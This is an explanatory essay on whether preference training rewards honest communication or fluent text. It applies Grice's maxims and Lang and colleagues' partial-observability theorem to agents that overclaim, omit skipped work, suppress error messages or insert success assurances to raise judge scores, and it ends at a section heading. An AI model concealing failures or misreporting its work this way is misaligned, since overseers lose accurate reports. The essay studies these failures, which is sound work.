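# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reward appropriate communication or only fluent text?

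## Preference training and what counts as appropriate communication

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that no program can mark right or wrong, such as tone, clarity, tact and the choice of what to leave out. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, and other developers of chat assistants use the method too. Many of those assistants now also work as agents that open files, run commands, and then write the user a message about what they did.

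A rater who compares two such messages can judge grammar, confidence, length, format and tone by reading alone. Together these make up surface fluency. Communicative appropriateness also requires the speaker to tell the listener what the listener needs in this situation, truthfully, in the right amount and in a form the listener can interpret. Linguists who work in pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, call the underlying ability pragmatic competence, and it includes grasping what a speaker implies without saying. Preference training might teach a model that ability, or it might only teach the model to produce text that looks like the work of a competent speaker. The mechanics of the training show how a model could learn to produce such text without gaining the ability.

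### From a comparison to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, one such model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and scraps of web-page metadata. The second step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on questions paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective, so that it learns to produce the answers. The InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 examples for this step.

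Developers next sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. The form of the question shapes the data. An early Anthropic interface, reproduced in Lambert's *Lecture 8*, had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer even when the two were equally good. Almost all developers then reduce each judgement to "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference usually counts the same as a strong one.

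From these pairs the developers train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score, *r*. The formula that links scores to choices comes from two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(B) - r(A))}$$

Here *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) is the probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B*. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when *A* scores one point higher, and 88% when *A* scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected).

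The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, with no separate measure of truth. The score rises with whatever features tended to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. In his lecture, Lambert lists what this one score has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. An answer that gains two points for its layout and loses one for its honesty ends up with a higher score.

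In the last step the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what raters want, a model free to chase the score would drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

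In this expression *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities lie, and β sets the price of the distance. The problem has an exact solution, with *Z*(*x*) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

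A mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed pattern in the model's answers. In an invented example, raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B* in 62 comparisons out of 100, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5, and the starting model gives *B* nine times as often as *A*. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of *A* by *e*⁵, or about 148, so the trained model gives *A* about sixteen times as often as *B*. These figures are only an illustration, because real training runs need not reach this optimum and the choice of β varies.

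Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term in *Z*(*x*). The *Z*(*x*) terms cancel when two answers to the same prompt go into the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train on the pairs directly. DPO relies on the same ratings, so it doesn't correct for anything the raters missed. DPO itself often causes what Lambert calls preference displacement, in which training widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by lowering the probability of both. This may shift probability towards text that nobody rated.

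### People, AI judges and programs as graders

The grader is whatever assigns the reward in training, and it doesn't have to be a person. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judge's verdict costs less than a cent, so much preference data now comes from models. From here on, "preference signal" means any judgement that ranks or scores outputs for training, whether it comes from people, a reward model or an AI judge.

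Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. When human raters each overlook different things, their errors cancel out over many pairs, but an AI judge with a fixed weakness errs in the same direction every time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of one such weakness, that AI judges can rely on confident closing language as a sign that an agent has finished its task. The rule of thumb has a limit for the faults at issue here, because averaging removes errors only when raters make them independently. If no rater can see what the agent did, they all share the same blind spot, and adding raters will not remove it.

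AI judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include having exactly five artefacts, drawing each from a different culture, conveying intrigue in the descriptions, and keeping the format consistent. Only one criterion mentions accuracy, alongside organisation and coherence, so a judge could tick nearly the whole list without finding out whether the artefacts exist.

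Programs are a third kind of grader. A test suite runs the agent's code, for example, or an answer checker compares a number with the known solution. Lambert calls training with these graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They check only the work, not the prose around it, so if the tests pass, an agent gets the same reward whether its report is accurate or inflated, unless the developers add a check on the report too.

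Current systems mix all of these. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs and then roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Newer recipes train specialist models separately and distil them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published full details of their mixtures, and Lambert adds that nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received. So a result about models trained on human choices in 2022 may not hold for an agent trained mostly on test suites. And when a commercial agent misreports its work, outsiders cannot say with confidence which stage of training caused this.

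### Maxims, implicature and politeness

The best-known account of what a listener may expect comes from the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. His cooperative principle asks speakers to make each contribution what the conversation requires at that point, given its accepted purpose. Under it fall four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more.
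- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity and being brief and orderly.

The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants, which breaks Quantity, and saying something without enough evidence, which breaks Quality. Anyone who writes a report on half-finished work faces this choice.

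The maxims also explain how people mean more than they say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I'm low on gas" and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The passer-by has not said that the station is open, but the driver assumes it is, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. Grice uses the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on his theory, stresses that the speaker communicates only if the hearer recognises what she intends him to understand.

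People often speak indirectly to be polite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that authors after Grice have used principles of politeness to explain implicature. For example, a reader who tells a novelist "The opening chapters are the strongest" implies that the ending is weaker but leaves her some dignity. Cognitive scientists have since formally modeled the compromise between informing listeners and sparing their feelings.

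Grice had in mind two people talking as equals. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy et al., 2024) restates his maxims for conversations between people and AI systems and adds two, benevolence and transparency. Transparency requires speakers to make clear the limits of what they know and can do. This maxim addresses a weakness that preference training may have produced. When Google fine-tuned its LaMDA model, human labellers often gave negative feedback to "I don't know" as a reply to "What is your favorite island in the world?", although a language model has no favourite island. This is an anecdote about one model, but it shows labellers marking down an accurate answer because another sounds more human.

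Miehling and colleagues also discuss grounding, the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking clarifying questions, acknowledging what was said, and repairing misunderstandings. They argue that the maxim of relevance already requires such acts, since a speaker who is unsure what the other person meant cannot know what would be relevant.

An attempt to measure the maxims can easily end up measuring surface fluency instead. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model responses, rightly distinguishes length and fluency, which describe a text, from maxims, which are norms that a text either meets or fails. In practice, though, its AI judge gives each response a yes or no per maxim without assessing factual correctness, and it counts Quality as met if the response seems stylistically genuine and reliable. This is defensible for an audit of style,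 but a false report in a trustworthy tone could pass.

### Misplaced indirectness, overclaiming and unreported actions

Preference signals may or may not penalise three faults, and all three need definitions that do not depend on reading a model's mind.

Indirectness, or conveying a message by implication, is a fault only when the listener cannot work out the message or needs it in plain words. A novelist can probably work out from a hint what her friend thinks of her ending. A tired engineer who reads "you may want to have another look at the backup job" may not realize that last night's backup failed. The same sentence could be good between colleagues who know each other's habits, so nobody can judge it without knowing the listener and what is at stake.

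A hedge differs from an implicature, though the two often use the same words. A hedge is a weakener, a word such as "perhaps" or "may" that lowers the confidence a statement expresses; a strengthener such as "certainly" raises it. "The bug may be in the parser" openly states a possibility. "You may want to have another look at the parser" also contains "may", but it can firmly imply that the parser is broken. Grice's test distinguishes the two, because a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. She can add "although I don't mean that anything is wrong with it" to the suggestion about the parser, whereas adding "and it certainly is" to "the bug may be in the parser" takes back the hedge. A study that only counts words like "may" will confuse hedges with implicatures.

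Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on the speaker's evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) derives this standard from Quantity and Quality together, which require the strength of an assertion to be in proportion to that evidence. It contrasts "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory" with a sentence that opens "Without question" and claims damage across every domain of cognitive function. The hedged version is appropriate if the evidence is a handful of studies, but the hedges would be misleading if the point were beyond dispute.

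An overclaim is a statement of more certainty, work or success than the speaker's own evidence supports. For agents, that evidence is unusually concrete. An agent leaves a full log of its tool calls and their results, and anyone with access can check its final report to the user against that log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a strict definition: an agent overclaims when evidence in its own context contradicts a claim in its final response. They stress that this definition requires no inference about intent and does not depend on whether the task succeeded. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the records without contradicting them. By their definition, an agent that writes "all tests pass" without having run them overclaims, even if the tests would have passed.

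Both definitions avoid the philosophical dispute over what a belief would be in an AI system. Miehling and colleagues separate truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, from honesty, which is agreement with what the speaker believes, and they acknowledge this dispute. An agent's log is narrower in scope than the facts of the world and, unlike a belief, can be inspected.

The remaining fault is the unreported action, which is something the agent did or failed to do that the user would want to know about but the report leaves out. Not every omission counts, because an agent may run two hundred commands on a task, and listing them all would violate the maxim of Quantity. But the user would want to know if the agent deleted a directory, switched off a failing test or skipped part of the work. As with overclaiming, the omission doesn't have to be intentional to be a fault. *Flout at Your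 Own Risk* (2026), a study of models that collaborate with each other in ordinary language, likewise treats omitting important information as a breach of the maxims and attributes no intention to the agent.

Indirectness is sometimes appropriate, but overclaiming and staying silent about a material action almost never are. A polite hint works when the listener sees through it and understands the true message, whereas an overclaim or omission works only if the listener doesn't see through it, and it leaves them with a false picture to act on. There are marginal exceptions, such as role-play characters who exaggerate with the user's consent. A user who says "just fix it, spare me the details" has also lowered what Quantity requires, but would presumably still want to hear about the deleted directory.

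### Ten files, six read

Suppose a user asks an agent to review ten source files for security problems. The agent opens six, finds two problems and stops. It could then write any of four reports, all of which describe the two problems in the same clear prose.

| Final report | By maxim | What a rater can tell from the report alone |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all ten files and found two problems." | Breaks Quality: the statement is false, and the agent's log contradicts it. | Nothing is amiss. The same sentence would be true of a full review. |
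| "I found two problems." | Each word is true. Breaks Quantity, and implies a full review. | At most, that the report gives no coverage. Whether there is a gap stays hidden. |
| "I concentrated on the core modules and found two problems." | Breaks Manner through ambiguity, and Quantity. | A careful reader may suspect a gap but cannot tell its size. |
| "I read six of the ten files and found two problems. These four remain unread: ..." | Meets all four. | The work is incomplete. |

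An agent can mislead a user by silence, without stating anything false. The user asked for ten files, and the agent skipped four. A cooperative speaker would have mentioned the skipped files, so the user infers from the agent's silence that it covered all ten. The implicature works as it did in the petrol station example, but here the implied claim is false.

A vague hint such as "concentrated on" combines misplaced indirectness with an unreported omission. The phrase might mean that the agent read ten files and gave some of them extra attention. Between people, such a hint can be a courtesy, but here there are no feelings to spare, and the user needs to know how many files the agent read.

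As the right-hand column shows, the plain admission is the only one of the four reports that lets a rater see for certain that the agent fell short. This is a problem for preference training because a rater who takes each report at face value compares a complete review with a partial one, and may reasonably choose the complete one without having any liking for dishonesty. If 62 raters in 100 choose that way, the reward model learns to score the report of a complete review higher. Theorists have worked out more generally what follows when raters see less than the agent did. Developers can help by telling raters to favour candour about gaps, but a rater without the log would then be rewarding sentences that sound candid, and could not catch an agent that read all ten files and claimed to have read only six.

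The agent could also have read the remaining four files, or asked at the start whether the six that handle payments would be enough for now. That question would be a grounding act, but a reward based only on the final report gives it no direct credit.

The example is close to real experiments. Smyth and colleagues ask agents to review sets of files, use the tool calls to determine which files each agent touched, and sort the incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and explicit overclaims. They call the last two misleading. Unlike the imagined rater, their AI judge receives the list of untouched files along with the report. Their prompts also ask agents to say how they scoped the review, so an agent that doesn't mention a gap leaves out something the user explicitly requested. Vague hints have no separate category, so the judge has to decide whether each one amounts to disclosure.

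### Checks that separate competence from appearance

A trained model may produce good reports because it is competent or because it has learned to appear competent. Three checks can help distinguish these explanations.

The most direct test is to change the facts, keep the wording and see whether the score changes. A researcher could give a grader the sentence "I reviewed all ten files" with a log that shows ten reads, then again with a log that shows six. If the scores match, the grader is rewarding the wording whether or not it is true. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a claimed accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report over the work, and that training on its verdicts may reinforce unsupported claims. In one case they cite, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its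 predictions, which raised its judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In another, SALMON, the assistant began appending verdicts that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until the developers added a principle against judging its own performance.

Graders can sometimes resist such talk. Yang and colleagues also cite a test with a GPT-4 judge in which fixed persuasive replies, containing self-praise but no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons, although more structured attacks did better. Researchers can also apply the same check to the trained model by keeping the request constant, varying how many files the agent has managed to read, and checking whether its report changes accordingly.

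Another check is to change the audience. A model that reports accurately because a user needs accuracy should keep doing so when it expects a different grader, or no grader at all. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning seems to tune models more and more closely to whatever they expect a grader to reward, sometimes so closely that they put finishing the task ahead of reporting honestly. Some adaptation to the audience is good communication, such as dropping jargon for a beginner. The warning sign is a change in content, such as a report that mentions the four unread files when a program will score the code but omits them when a reader will score the summary.

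The last check is whether skill at explaining language carries over to the model's own conduct. Most tests of pragmatic understanding require the model, as a reader, to say what a speaker implied, but a model can perform differently as a speaker. *Flout at Your Own Risk* reports that models failed pragmatically both as speakers and as listeners, though as listeners they showed some ability to recover when a partner had broken a maxim. Miehling and colleagues tested how well various models understand the conversational maxims and found that a model's internal ranking of the maxims can distort its interpretation of them. Neither result shows how an agent will describe its own unfinished work. A model might correctly explain why "I concentrated on the core modules" misleads the user and then write that sentence at the end of its next task, so the test has to put the same model in both roles.

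## What theory predicts when raters see only the message

The rater in the ten-files example saw a clean report but no log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses in general how training affects a model when its raters are in that position. Earlier proofs about RLHF assumed that raters see everything that happens, in which case their choices reveal how good each course of events was, and training on those choices steers the model towards the best behaviour. But ChatGPT users were already rating answers without seeing the web pages the model had read to write them.

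### What the reward learns from a partial view

An agent's work produces a sequence of events *s* with a true value *G*(*s*). The rater sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log with some lines missing, and forms a belief *B* about which events could have produced it. The rater values the observation at the average of *G* under that belief. The rater chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values.

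The learning algorithm treats each choice as a verdict on what actually happened. Given unlimited data, it infers

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot|O(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,]$$

Training then looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average *G*_obs, written *J*_obs, while the user wants the one with the highest average *G*, written *J*. So the model learns to do whatever makes the rater believe that things went well. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO.

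In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add code to its command that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further *r*, because the user would rather know. If the log shows only the driver installation, either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −4 − *r*. A rater who puts probability *p* on the hidden failure values this log at 1 − *p*(5 + *r*), while a log that shows the failure gets −4. Hiding therefore scores better whenever *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*). If *r* is 5, the incentive to hide disappears only when the rater thinks a hidden failure is at least 50% likely. If *r* is 0, meaning the rater minds the failure but not the hiding, the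 incentive remains unless the rater is certain that the agent hid a failure.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater's mistakes can go in two directions. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*_obs, or zero. Averaging each over everything a policy does gives *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

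- Deceptive inflation: *E*⁺ is higher, and so is *J*_obs. The policy looks better to the rater, and the rater overrates it more.
- Overjustification: *E*⁻ is lower, and so is *J*. The policy corrects the rater's undervaluation, at a cost to the real work.

Neither definition refers to intentions. Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the rater better informed. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an advisor on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would do, and has no time left to plan. In an installation example, the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want, because the rater distrusts a short one. The long log breaks Grice's maxim of Quantity.

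The central theorem concerns naive RLHF, in which the algorithm assumes that raters see everything. Suppose a policy is optimal under naive RLHF but not truly optimal. Then, compared with a truly optimal policy that naive RLHF would not select, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity:

$$E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

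The policy that training selects has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly optimal one, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the selected policy must cause more overestimation or less underestimation. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this result by saying that a worse policy can be selected only if the rater's errors favour it by enough to make up for its lower *J*.

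This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it holds only under certain conditions. It does not imply that raters with a partial view always produce a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the rater overrates the selected policy but it is still the best available, and others in which the rater underrates it but it is still poor.

The theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that the rater computes expected values and holds beliefs that depend on the observation but not on which policy produced it. The paper acknowledges that real people don't behave this way, but considers the assumption about the rater optimistic because real raters may well do worse.

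Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that tell the rater how things went, a restriction that matters more here. They mention a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but they set that problem aside. A final report also tells the rater how things went, so it falls under this exclusion. One way to include it in the model is to count the report's text as part of the state, much as the suppressed error messages already are. The theorem then applies, but this extends their analysis.

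### A worked example of concealment

In an invented example, an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks. A success is worth 1 to the user, an admitted failure 0 and a hidden failure −1, because the user then relies on something broken. The rater sees only the final message. If the message is "done" and the rater thinks it has probability *q* of being true, the rater values it at *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1.

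An honest policy writes "done" after the 60% of tasks that succeed and reports failure on the other 40%, so it earns 0.6(2*q* − 1). A concealing policy writes "done" every time and earns 2*q* − 1.

| Rater's belief in "done" (*q*) | Honest policy earns | Concealing policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

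The true values are 0.6 for the honest policy and 0.2 for the concealing one, whatever the rater believes. But the concealing policy still scores higher whenever *q* exceeds 0.5.

At *q* = 0.6, the concealing agent's "done" is true 60% of the time. The rater is calibrated to this and estimates that policy's value correctly, at 0.2. But the rater applies the same discount to the honest agent, whose "done" is always true. In the theorem's terms, this is deceptive inflation without overjustification, because *E*⁺ rises from 0 to 0.48 when the agent conceals, while *E*⁻ stays at 0.48.

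The outcome depends on how bad a hidden failure is and how hard the tasks are. If the penalty for a hidden failure is *h* instead of 1, a rater prefers "done" to an admission only when *q* exceeds *h*/(1 + *h*). With *h* at 3, the threshold is 75%, so a rater who thinks "done" has a 60% chance of being true would prefer the admission. With the original penalty of 1, a rater calibrated to the concealing policy would prefer an admission if the agent succeeded less than half the time. The incentive to conceal is therefore strongest when the agent usually succeeds and raters think hidden failures are mild, which probably describes a lot of routine work.

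Raters can reward misplaced indirectness in the same way. After a failure, an agent might write "I've made the changes we discussed". If the rater thinks this probably means the agent succeeded, the message scores higher than a plain admission of failure, even though it may contain nothing false.

### Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a grader that knows the right answer can reward overclaiming. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) discuss plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

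Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pre-training, before any rater is involved. Nobody can work out an obscure birthday from a pattern, and the researchers derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The bound requires the model's probabilities to be well calibrated, which standard pre-training encourages. Later training could still teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

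They argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages saying "I don't know". A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, the closest of the ten to a preference signal, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Judging by its rubric, "I don't know" could still score below a "fair" answer that contains a hallucination.

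Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model with confidence *c*, the expected score of answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *c* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to *t* = 0, where any guess is worth making. The break-even point has the same form as in the concealment example, where a cost of 3 for hidden failures also required 75% confidence. There, however, the confidence in question was the rater's confidence in the agent's word.

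Kalai and colleagues' argument is about benchmarks rather than human raters. They suggest that optimising models for benchmarks may foster hallucination, but they do not trace this effect through a training run. Their argument applies more directly when a program assigns the reward, because training then maximises the right-or-wrong score itself.

Their argument also covers whether a model answers, but not how it words the answer. A test suite doesn't score an agent's report, so it gives the agent a reason to attempt the task but no direct reason to misdescribe the attempt.

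### The argument of "The Polite Liar"

DeVilling (2025) makes a more sweeping claim in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical preprint. The paper assumes that raters prefer confident, comprehensive answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. It argues that a model trained on such preferences learns to follow Grice's maxims in ways that satisfy users, whether or not its claims are warranted. On this account, the model says more than it can justify under Quantity, puts fluency before grounding under Quality, and favours pleasing answers over correct ones under Relation. It observes Manner by hiding uncertainty to make the text easier to read.

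DeVilling then argues that none of the rewarded qualities encodes truth, so that in RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards accuracy as such. DeVilling draws here on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for how things are. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. A model rewarded for the impression it makes would be a bullshitter in this sense, even if it has no intentions.

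The step from indifference to bullshit follows if one accepts Frankfurt's definition. The premise about raters is an assumption supported by citations, and researchers have since measured raters' biases directly. One of the citations is weak evidence for the premise. Ayers and colleagues (2023) found that evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians', but did not separately assess accuracy, so the result can't show that the evaluators chose style over truth.

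It is defensible to say that training rewards accuracy only as far as the grader can detect it, but too strong to say that truth has no influence on the reward. In the model of Lang and colleagues, a rater who sees and understands what happened values it correctly, so training rewards accuracy wherever raters can recognise it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which would be hard to explain if truth had no influence.

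The illustrations do not show how much RLHF contributes either. In one, a model without a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo. In another, a model writes code for a library that doesn't exist. A pre-trained model could do both, since it learns to produce likely text. Only a comparison of the same model before and after RLHF could measure RLHF's contribution. DeVilling acknowledges that the paper is conceptual and its examples only illustrative.

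The paper's better point is about calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of fifty questions, gets 35 right, and words every answer as "The answer is X". Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the reader gets fifty flat assertions and can't tell that about fifteen are wrong. DeVilling proposes comparing the confidence a text expresses with the evidence behind it, aiming for a ratio of about one. Nobody can yet compute this ratio reliably, and DeVilling calls measuring evidential support an open problem. Still, the ratio would reflect overconfident wording, which a score for correct answers misses.

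The concealing agent in the worked example fits Frankfurt's description because it writes "done" whatever happened. Another agent might admit the failures raters can detect and conceal the rest. It would score at least as well but would have to tell the two kinds of failure apart, which makes it closer to Frankfurt's liar.

### Distrust, logs and discovered falsehoods

Raters might learn not to take "done" at face value. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between *J*_obs and *J* disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly. In the worked example, such a rater would believe the honest agent completely and the concealing one 60% of the time, so the policies would earn their true values of 0.6 and 0.2. They call this case unrealistic. Raters usually compare anonymous messages, and a reward model that reads only the message has to give identical messages the same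 score.

General suspicion is a poor substitute. If *q* falls below 0.5 in the worked example, honesty does beat concealment. But if the rater gives every reported failure 0, an agent that never writes "done", even after a success, earns 0 and beats both. Something similar happens in the CUDA example. When the installation is too likely to fail to be worth trying, the best policy is to stop after the driver. But a sufficiently suspicious rater takes the short log for a hidden failure, so training favours a visible attempt at the installation anyway.

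Lang and colleagues also show that in some situations raters cannot avoid a bad outcome, however they choose. In their example, the best action usually produces the same observation as an inferior one but occasionally fails visibly. If raters favour the shared observation, training selects the inferior action, because that action always produces it. If they disfavour it, training selects the action that fails visibly.

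Developers could instead correct for what raters believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching a video thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. Developers who know this can attribute the praise to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction on four settings of their installation examples, and it found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction has limits even when developers know the rater's beliefs exactly. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices don't show how the rater values each case.

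Showing raters the log is more direct. If they see and understand everything, the theorem gives no reason to expect concealment. But Lang and Forré point out that someone with the full record may still be unable to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a hard conjecture. An agent's log can also run to thousands of lines.

Li and colleagues propose delegating the reading to an AI monitor. In their formal game, the monitor reads the whole record and writes a critique, which a verifier checks against the record. Each verified deception reduces the agent's reward. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is honest if an honest policy is among the truly best ones and the expected penalty for any dishonest policy exceeds the advantage it gains from the evaluator's errors. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough to keep good critiques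 ranked above bad ones and the penalty remains sufficient. The guarantee therefore depends on the verifier recognising misleading silence as well as false statements. They report improvements in tests on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Raters may also punish falsehoods they discover. In the worked example, this matters only after a failure, when an admission earns 0. If the rater checks the log one time in ten and trusts "done" completely otherwise, a false "done" earns an average of 0.9 minus a tenth of the penalty. For admitting the failure to score better, the penalty has to exceed 9, or nine times the value of a success. If the rater values an unchecked "done" at only 0.2, a penalty above 1.8 is enough.

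Pairwise choices make it hard to penalize rarely discovered falsehoods heavily. Suppose raters compare a false claim that a task is done with an admission that it failed, and one in ten checks the log. If those who check always reject the false claim and the others always prefer it, it still wins 90% of the comparisons. The reward model learns to score it higher because the choices don't record how strongly the raters who checked objected. Developers would have to record the severity of the offence separately or make discovery much more common.

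Users may also rate a message before they can tell whether it was true. For example, a user may give a rating today and discover next week that the backup never ran. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one in Lang and colleagues, whose analysis ends with the interaction. It considers what users decide afterwards and how those decisions turn out. Feedback given in hindsight could penalise a falsehood that looked fine at first, but only if its consequences have come to light by the time the user gives it.

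### From an incentive to a behaviour

In theory, an incentive to conceal can lead a trained model to hide its failures occasionally or almost always. The theorem describes the policy that would score best, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep real training well short of it. Suppose the starting model writes a false "done" after 1 failure in 100, and β, the weight on this penalty, is 0.1. If the reward is on the scale of the worked example and raters believe "done" with *q* = 0.6, a false "done" scores 0.2 more than an admission. By the formula for the trained model, the odds of a false "done" are then multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to roughly 7%. If raters trust "done" completely, the gap is 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the model writes a false "done" after more than 99% of failures.

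Lang and colleagues' experiments do not show which of these to expect from a real assistant. They simulated a rater, gave the algorithm the exact choice probabilities, and computed the best policy for two small decision problems. The results matched the predicted thresholds perfectly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings in the other. This checks the algebra, but the agent chose among a handful of actions and wrote no text. Language models do seem able to respond to incentives of this kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning was far more sensitive than an early one to whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

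## What human raters and reward models score

How strongly training pushes a model towards confident wording depends on what its graders reward. DeVilling assumed that raters like confidence, and the worked example of concealment assumed a value for how much a rater trusts "done". An audit can replace such assumptions with measurements. The researcher changes how certain an answer sounds, keeps its content as constant as possible, and compares the ratings or the reward model's scores.

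### Assertive answers and missed errors

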